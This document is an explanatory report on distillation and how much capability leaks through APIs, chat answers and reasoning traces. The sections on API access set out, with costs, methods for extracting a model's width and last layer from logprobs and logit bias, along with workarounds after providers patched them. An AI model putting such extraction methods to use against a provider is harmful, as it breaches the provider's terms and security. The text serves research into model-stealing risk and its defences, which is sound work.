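# How much capability leaks through different ways of selling AI output

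## What a buyer can learn from AI output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the text their models write, and a customer that also builds AI can use it to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes distillation as an efficient way to move skills from a large model to a smaller one. It adds that how good the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs its makers can get and how much computing power they have.

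Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes contentious when customers distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of this in a February 2026 statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

How much a rival can take depends in part on what the seller delivers. The main forms of sale are:

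- API access, where the customer's own software sends any text and receives the model's continuation, sometimes with the probabilities behind each token
- a chat assistant, which gives answers to a person through a website or app
- a reasoning model, which writes a long working (the reasoning trace) before its answer; the seller may show the trace, summarize it or hide it
- an agent, which works through a task with tools such as a code editor or a browser, and leaves a record of its steps
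- a finished artifact, such as a program, a proof or a candidate drug, with no access to the model that made it
- a service that the company runs with a model it keeps to itself

A company could choose how to sell AI output with the aim of limiting copying, a strategy called here nonproliferation by product design. Whether it can work depends on each product's imitable signal, the information it reveals that a rival can use to make its own model more capable.

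### How a model writes, and how another learns from it

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary is fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about 100,000 for GPT-4. From all the text so far, the model computes one number, the logit $z_i$, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities:

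$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1; a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The probabilities in each round depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and can total a trillion or more.

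Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. To distil from text, a rival collects prompts $x$ and the teacher's answers $y$, and runs the student over each answer. At every position the training program looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and shifts the parameters so as to raise it. Formally, it minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

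The shift is large when the student gave the teacher's token a low probability, and close to zero when the student would have produced that token anyway.

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning, which was training a small network to match all the probabilities a large network produces, including those for wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) calls these probabilities soft targets. A large network might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot, and such ratios reveal something about how the network generalizes. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the paper's large network made 67 errors and a small network trained on its own made 146. The same small network made 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

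Buyers of commercial models usually don't get the full list of probabilities. As the newsletter Interconnects points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the APIs do not expose what the 2015 method needs, so distillation today usually means fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Working without the list mainly makes distillation less efficient. Sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells training tools. A rival who asks the same question often enough will see how the teacher's answers are distributed, which the list would show without repeated queries.

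Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without any text from a teacher. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Thinking Machines compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which move decided the game. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text gives the student excellent examples, but they come from situations that a novice seldom reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it soon reaches situations its training didn't cover, and its errors compound. RL avoids this problem because the model practises on its own mistakes, but it can only strengthen what the model already sometimes gets right.

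A teacher is attractive largely because it avoids much of the computation that trial and error requires. Thinking Machines trained a small open model on mathematics with RL, then used the result to teach a copy of the original model by scoring each token of the student's attempts. The student caught up in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the whole procedure needed 50 to 100 times less computation. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that sparse rewards suit discovering better behaviour, while dense supervision by a teacher suits compressing it into a student. A buyer of AI output gets the results of a search that somebody else has already run. The speed-up Thinking Machines found is a best case, though, because the student started from the same parameters as the teacher and could use the teacher's probabilities,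 advantages that a rival with only text lacks.

### Parameters, behaviour and ability

A rival might want any of three things, and a product can protect one while giving away another. One is the model's parameters, which would give the rival the model itself to run without limit. None of the forms of sale above gives buyers the parameters, although researchers have recovered a single layer of some commercial models through APIs that returned token probabilities.

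Copying a model's behaviour means giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Hinton and colleagues argued that a network's knowledge can also be seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with a very different architecture can learn, and that people too readily equate this knowledge with the network's parameter values. But Thinking Machines warns that student models can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

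The ability to solve new problems is the most valuable capability and the hardest to judge from a list of matching answers. A student model can learn it from training data that seems unrelated. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student, which at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they corrected one number, the student's general bias against answering "3", it misread 14 and got 98.6% right. It could recognize threes because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had shown how much each one resembled a 3. Whether language models can learn to solve unfamiliar problems this way is a much harder question that experiments have to settle.

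### Four questions to ask of any product

An API customer who is training a student model on the output can choose which tasks to send. Someone who wants a model with strong scientific reasoning will send hard scientific questions, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and can send more of whatever the student still gets wrong. The buyer of a finished program sees the output for one task, which was chosen to meet a business need and may not teach the student anything new. The choice of tasks matters because more data does not reliably help. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher model's outputs made a student worse.

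How much a buyer can learn also depends on how much of the process the product shows. For the same problem, a seller can deliver only a verdict, an answer, the full working, or a record of an agent's work that includes its false starts and repairs. The more of the process a student model sees, the less it has to discover by trial and error.

How much a buyer can learn also depends on how many examples a dollar buys. Thinking Machines' student model reached 60% on AIME 2024, a math competition, after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with a teacher model's worked answers. From the learning curve, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. Later gains need several times as many examples as early ones, so a price per answer that hardly matters for the first thousand can decide whether the rest are worth buying. A company that sells drug candidates, by contrast, may have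 only a handful to offer at any price.

If a buyer can check results against a test suite or known answers, it can discard the teacher's mistakes before training. But it can also use the same check to reward its own model in RL, and then it needs the teacher less. Where there is no easy check, the teacher's judgement may be hard to get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum lists grading as a method of distillation, in which a rival has a strong model mark answers and explain its criteria, then trains on the explanations.

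### One maths problem, sold four ways

Suppose a rival sends a teacher model one competition problem. The seller could tell the rival whether its own attempt is right. It could return a 300-token solution or a 6,000-token reasoning trace. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports a similar average, 6,130 tokens, for traces from DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese reasoning model. The seller could also return the 300-token solution with the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

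Information theory gives each of these a maximum size. Picking one option out of $n$ takes at most $\log_2 n$ bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens,

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$$

so no token can carry more than about 16.6 bits. For the probability lists, assume that the seller reports each number with 16 bits of precision.

| What the buyer receives | Calculation | Maximum |
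|---|---|---|
| Verdict | one yes or no | 1 bit |
| Answer, 300 tokens | 300 × 16.6 | about 5,000 bits |
| Reasoning trace, 6,000 tokens | 6,000 × 16.6 | about 100,000 bits |
| Answer with full probability lists | 300 × 100,000 × 16 | 480 million bits |

These figures are upper limits, and real text carries far less information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that the average falls to about 11 bits per token just because some tokens are much more common than others. A model well into its training can also use context to predict the next token, which then carries perhaps 3 bits of new information. At that rate, the answer carries about 900 bits and the trace about 18,000. The verdict carries a full bit only if right and wrong were equally likely beforehand. If the rival was already 90% sure, it carries 0.47 bits.

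A larger problem is that bits do not measure usefulness. If a seller delivered 300 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the bit count would be at its maximum, but a student would learn nothing from them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates random information from structural information, the part that a learner with limited computing power can turn into reusable patterns. The paper's other example is the opposite case. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman play starting from only the rules, with no human games. By classical measures it received almost no information, and its skill came from computation.

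RL on language models poses the same problem for the table. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on 5.3 million attempts at problems. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, counts this as 5.3 million bits, one for each attempt. Just 53 reasoning traces of 6,000 tokens could hold that many bits at most, yet training on 53 worked solutions would hardly have done the same job. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which labels itself speculative, offers the explanation that every bit in RL concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in a text concern its wording. On this view, RL moves a model a short way in exactly the right direction, but could never teach it language from scratch. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative guesses that because RL provides so few bits, it produces skills that are deep in the trained areas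 but spread little beyond them. If that is right, a rival might pick up a narrow skill from very little material, but would need a great deal to gain broad competence.

A ceiling on the information per token can still rule out some leaks. The same Oxford analysis assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, or 30 trillion bits. A buyer would need about 1.8 trillion tokens to receive that many bits, even if each token carried the theoretical maximum. Interconnects estimates that the two largest campaigns in Anthropic's statement totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Text sold at that scale therefore cannot contain a full copy of a model that size, though it may well contain enough to improve another model.

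### What to measure instead

Researchers and companies mostly measure leaked capability by training a student model on the teacher's outputs and testing it on a benchmark. They report the gain, or uplift, along with the number of queries and the money or computing time spent. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of that document, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields both roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement on tests of agents in coding, offensive hacking or biology.

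The time a rival saves would often be the most informative measure, but it is the hardest to get because it requires estimating when the rival would have reached the same capability on its own. According to Interconnects, the gains from the 2026 campaigns probably won't be easy to express as a time gap.

An accuracy test straight after distillation can also understate what the buyer has gained. Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$. A student model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it within 100 attempts, and RL can then reinforce the attempts that worked. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in small models on mathematics, distillation did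 more than RL to raise pass@k at high $k$, while RL did more to raise plain accuracy.

All of these numbers depend on the baseline, and the right one is what the rival could have achieved without this teacher:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{score with this teacher} - \text{score of the best alternative at the same cost}$$

A rival without access to a teacher's output can usually improve its model some other way, so the teacher's contribution should be measured against those alternatives. Javaheri and colleagues trained models on the same questions with distillation alone, RL alone, and distillation followed by RL. RL alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination did best. For a rival that can run RL, the teacher's contribution is therefore the difference between the combination and RL alone. Another alternative is a free teacher. In their study of reconstructing hidden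 reasoning, Zhang and colleagues include a student trained on the traces of a weak open model, to see what the stronger commercial one adds. The comparison should also include the student before any of this training, because fine-tuning can make it worse. One of their students, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 71.2% to 61.0% on a set of 500 maths problems after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers alone. In the 2015 digit experiment, the small network that made 146 errors had no safeguards against overfitting, so a better-trained one might have closed some of the gap without a teacher.

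Thinking Machines quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that show how much the choice matters. RL raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. From a similar start, a teacher that scored the student's own attempts token by token raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. That was 19.4 points above the starting score and 6.8 points above RL, with about 16,000 fewer processor hours. The saved hours may matter more than the points to a company short of chips, and Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. The shortcut is limited because large-scale RL has to run on the student's own attempts, which no other model can supply.

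Transcripts that are worth a lot to a rival can also lose most of their value quickly once other models can teach the same skills. In February 2026, Interconnects described Claude as unusually valuable for teaching other models agentic work, but expected that advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up. In mathematics, many capable teacher models were already available.

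## API access that returns token probabilities

Some APIs return token probabilities along with the model's text. A buyer can use the probabilities to set up equations and try to solve for the model's parameters, or train a student model on them, since they carry more information than the text alone. Training on the probabilities helps a rival far more, although solving for parameters has produced more surprising papers.

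### Solving for a model's parameters

In 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, a smaller machine-learning company, sold predictions from models much simpler than today's. Their services returned a label, such as "spam", with a precise confidence score. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the scores could be used to reconstruct the whole model.

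The easiest target was logistic regression. This kind of model takes $d$ input numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who knows the probability can undo the squeeze:

$$\log\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitably varied queries are enough to solve for all of them. On the paper's test sets this took 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on how many weights the model has, not on the amount of training data. On Amazon's live service, copying a model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The researchers had trained that model in their own account as a stand-in for a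 victim's.

Neural networks were harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to fit a solution by gradual adjustment. Copying a small network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. Returning only labels, without scores, did not stop the copying, though Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries.

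At five queries per parameter, extracting a model with a trillion parameters would take five trillion queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists further obstacles to using the older methods on language models. These models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. They also contain components that the older methods cannot handle, and their APIs report numbers at limited precision. Despite these obstacles, an attacker can still extract the last layer.

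### Why the last layer shows

After reading a text, a language model ends up with a hidden vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers from which it predicts the next token. The number $d$ is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary and $d$ columns, and it produces the logits:

$$z = Wh$$

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it computes all 100,000 logits from 4,096 numbers.

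A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows what an outsider can do with this. Let the last layer be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that three prompts lead to the hidden vectors $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$. The outsider sees neither $W$ nor these vectors, only the logits, with one column for each prompt:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&-1\\2&1&3\\3&4&2\\0&5&-5\\1&-2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

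The third column is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give some mixture of the first two columns. The number of independent columns in a matrix is its rank. Here the rank is 2, so the outsider learns that the width is 2. For $n$ prompts, $Z = WH$, where $H$ has $d$ rows. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of $Z$ stops growing at $d$, however many prompts the outsider sends.

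The columns of $Z$ also reveal $W$, up to a change of coordinates. Doubling every entry of $W$ and halving every hidden vector would leave the logits unchanged. More generally, replacing $W$ with $WG$ and each hidden vector $h$ with $G^{-1}h$ gives the same logits for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, since $(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$, so it is impossible to distinguish $W$ from $WG$ with any number of queries.

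With real models, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the outputs vary in each direction, and count the directions that stand out from the noise. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths were public and came within one of the right number on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

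### What the attacks recovered

No commercial API returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities ("logprobs") of the five likeliest tokens, but it also had a setting, the logit bias, with which customers could add a number $B$ to the logit of any token they chose. Developers used it to forbid or encourage particular words. An attacker could use it to push four arbitrary tokens into the top five, next to the model's usual favourite $R$. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share, so the constant drops out of any comparison between two of them:

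$$z_i - z_R = \log q_i - \log q_R - B$$

Here $q_i$ and $q_R$ are the probabilities the API reports with the bias applied. At four tokens per call, one complete column takes 25,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct width of each.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
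|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

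Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and did publish a number. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. The figure is partly a guess. Their measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and about 500 corrupted responses would explain the excess.

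Four dollars is remarkably little for ada's last layer, which holds some 51 million numbers, given a vocabulary of about 50,000. But a last layer is useless without the rest of the model, which computes the hidden vector it works on. If Finlayson and colleagues are right about the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and if it had around 7 billion active parameters, as they guess, its last layer made up about 6% of them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer down, because the steps before the last one are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of the theft. A competitor would mostly learn roughly how big the model was, and so perhaps what it cost to run. That is commercially useful, but it does not improve the competitor's own model.

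OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Around 4 March 2024, OpenAI's logit bias stopped affecting the log probabilities returned to customers, so they could no longer look up the probability of any token they chose. Users worked this out in the developer-forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* and noticed that they could now see the 20 most likely tokens instead of the top five.

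That made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues had a version that used no log probabilities. It raised the bias on a token until the model began to write that token, and the bias needed showed how far the token had been behind the top one. This took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for their best method. Finlayson and colleagues found a shortcut that also works in the toy model. Someone who already has the first two columns and learns that a new one begins $-1, 3$ can solve for the mixture and calculate the other three numbers without further queries. For a model the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, with the five log probabilities of the old API, the shortcut reduced the calls per column from 25,000 to about 800.

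This method is still impractical for collecting training data, because each token of an answer needs its own column and a 300-token answer would take 240,000 calls. A rival who wants to train on probabilities therefore depends on the ones the API normally returns.

### Probabilities as a training signal

The text of an answer shows which token the teacher model produced at each position, while the probabilities also show the alternatives and how likely each one was. Even a short list can reveal more than the seller intended. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on a model's top 20 logits could predict, better than chance, features of the input that the question was not about.

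The largest controlled study of learning from full probabilities is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Working at Apple, they trained students from scratch on web text, with the teacher's complete list of probabilities as the target at every position. Teachers and students ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the longest runs used 512 billion tokens. The measure was cross-entropy, which is how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Their results fit a formula of this shape:

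$$L_S = L_T + k\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the cross-entropies of student and teacher, $N$ is the student's size and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor $k$ depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could have reached alone, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ increase, the last term shrinks and $L_S$ approaches $L_T$. A student that learns directly from text is not limited by a teacher, and with enough data or computing power it always matches or outperforms the distilled one.

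Distillation is therefore worthwhile only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If someone has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total computation. A rival that buys API access meets the second condition because another company has already paid for the teacher. The threshold still applies, which suggests that probabilities help most when computing power or data is scarce.

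A stronger teacher can, however, produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found that as teachers improved, students improved at first but eventually got worse, because they could no longer imitate the teacher. Someone training a small model may therefore get better results by copying a cheaper model than the most expensive one on sale.

These results measure how well models that are small by current standards predict general web text. A rival who buys from a leading API usually has a pretrained model already and wants particular skills, such as agentic coding, that raw web text teaches poorly. Ordinary training could take much longer to catch up on such skills, but the study did not measure this.

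When Busbridge and colleagues trained students on probabilities for only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, out of about 32,000, the students' cross-entropy rose by 0.11 from around 2.4. Mixing in some ordinary training on the text itself removed nearly all of that increase.

The notation in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) helps to explain why. The usual method rescales both models' probabilities so that the listed tokens add up to 100%. Suppose the listed tokens account for 95% of the teacher's probability but only 60% of the student's. After rescaling, the two can match perfectly, while the student still puts 40% of its probability on tokens that the teacher almost never uses. Training on the actual text corrects this, because it penalizes the student for any probability it puts on other tokens. The buyer doesn't pay extra for the text, which comes with the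 probabilities. It is less clear whether this correction works as well with 20 listed tokens as with 128.

### A teacher that marks the student's own work

On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities differently. The student writes its own attempt at a problem, and the teacher reads it and reports how likely it would have been to write each token. At every position $t$ the student then receives a reward:

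$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token the student wrote, and $y_{<t}$ is everything it had written before. If both models gave the token 90% probability, the reward is zero. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher 1%, the reward is $\log(0.01/0.5)$, about $-3.9$, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token. The average reward over many attempts, with its sign reversed, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's.

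Thinking Machines illustrates this token-by-token scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. A small student model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher model gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began each misguided line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding reasoning.

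With this kind of marking, Thinking Machines' student went from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 using about 77,000 prompts, instead of an estimated 1.6 million further worked answers. The company estimated that this took about one-thirtieth of the computation, including the computation used to run the teacher. In another experiment, the student came close to its teacher on the whole benchmark after 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem. This was again the easy case, in which the teacher was trained from the student's own base model, but the result suggests that a seller would not limit this method much by restricting the number of different questions.

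It is uncertain how well on-policy distillation carries over to an unrelated teacher. According to the abstract of *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the two models need compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher has to offer something the student has not already met in training. Token-by-token marking is also simplest when both models split text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often don't.

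The API is the greater obstacle for a rival. The teacher has to score text that it did not write, but in 2023 OpenAI removed the option of getting log probabilities for the customer's own text. A rival could try to get round this by sending the student's attempt repeatedly, one token longer each time, and asking for the top 20 candidates for the next token. An attempt of 6,000 tokens would take 6,000 calls and about 18 million input tokens. The tokens that most need correcting are also the most likely to be missing from the top 20, because the teacher gives them a low probability.

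None of this applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Thinking Machines notes that any such model can serve as the marker if its user can compute log probabilities. A rival can therefore get this training signal and pay only to run the model.

### Which APIs still return probabilities

OpenAI withholds log probabilities for its reasoning models, and has done so since the earliest, o1-preview, according to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread that ran until March 2026, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, lists log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models.

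In January 2026, a developer reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models still returned log probabilities with reasoning switched off, though the list came back empty when the developer also asked for output in a fixed format. GPT-4.1 nano, an older and smaller model, accepts requests for the log probabilities of the top 20 tokens, as a user confirmed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

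Whether Google returns log probabilities has depended on how the customer connects. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Gemini 2.0 user was told that the OpenAI-compatible version of the API did not yet support them. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues analysed log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. They could tell which number format a model used internally from 20 log probabilities in a single response, another small technical leak of no obvious help to a student model.

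These reports all predate the models that OpenAI and Google sell in late 2026, which may have different rules. As of early 2026, a buyer could get short lists of probabilities from older models and from newer ones with reasoning switched off, but not from OpenAI's models at their strongest.

A rival probably loses little from that restriction. Once a reasoning model has worked out a solution, most of the final answer follows from the working, so its token probabilities would mostly be close to 100%. The model makes the more informative choices earlier, in the reasoning trace.

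Ordinary customers lose a useful tool when providers stop returning log probabilities. Several of the complaints on OpenAI's forum come from developers who used them to judge how confident a model was when classifying items, and one of these developers, after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, asked what to use instead. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should keep returning log probabilities, partly because customers can use them to detect when a provider has quietly changed its model.

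## Chat answers and openly shown reasoning

A chat assistant gives its users text and no token probabilities. In 2023 several groups trained small models on answers from ChatGPT and other OpenAI models. The small models picked up the style of the answers but gained little knowledge. In 2025 researchers trained models on the full reasoning traces that some newer models displayed, and the trained models became much better at mathematics and coding. The traces explain part of the difference, but the models trained in 2025 were also stronger to begin with.

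### The imitation wave of 2023

In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that could continue text but often failed to follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, a university team (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow them. Starting from 175 human-written examples, the team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five team members preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

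A similar project, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it didn't need to buy any answers. Training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost about $300. GPT-4 then scored several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. It gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, and the claim of "90% ChatGPT quality" was based on these scores. LMSYS called the test non-scientific and noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of maths and code, two areas in which Vicuna was weak.

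Results like these persuaded many people that OpenAI and its competitors would soon have no technical advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers where people talked to ChatGPT bots. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material to fine-tune GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA.

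About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and programming, the students did no better than the models they started from, and training on more conversations did not help. The pattern is clearest on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

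| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write and answer trivia questions in the style of the test. Training on these closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may reflect format rather than knowledge, because the test requires an exact match. Students trained on the trivia questions had learned to answer in a few words, while those trained on broad conversations had learned to chat.

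The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without the students' training also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. This was close to the 83% agreement between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, about a reinforcement learning algorithm, the student reproduced ChatGPT's layout of overview, list and summary but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors, so human ratings overstated how much capability had transferred.

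Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to draw on knowledge it already has. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. Switching to a larger LLaMA improved scores much more than adding ChatGPT conversations did. They expected companies with a large lead in pretraining to keep it, and companies that had only fine-tuned someone else's model to be easier to copy.

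This result was sound for the models of early 2023. It applied to weak student models trained only by fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers, and Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that a rival might do better by also using the teacher model for reinforcement learning.

### What openly shown reasoning added

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning traces anyone could read. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports the results of fine-tuning six open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The models came from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family and had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek used no RL on these students. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the problems on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o, a much more expensive OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, solved 9.3%.

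In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them from maths competitions and exams, and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which showed its reasoning at the time. They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

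In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 1.2 million examples. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to help choose the questions, the teacher and the number of answers per question. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, and the student had 7 billion parameters.

| Student | Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
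|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 32B | 1,000 from Gemini | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 32B | 800,000 from R1 | 26.7 → 72.6 | 84.0 → 94.3 | 49.0 → 62.1 |
| OpenThoughts' student, 7B | 1.2 million from QwQ-32B | 15.0 → 69.0 | 70.8 → 90.0 | 24.6 → 53.7 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's gain there is from 8 solved to 15. DeepSeek did not publish starting scores for its student, so the table approximates them with those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a sibling of the model DeepSeek started from.

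s1 did somewhat better with a trick that required no further training. Whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, the researchers' software deleted the stop signal and inserted the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. With this addition s1 scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, while its teacher scored 60.0%.

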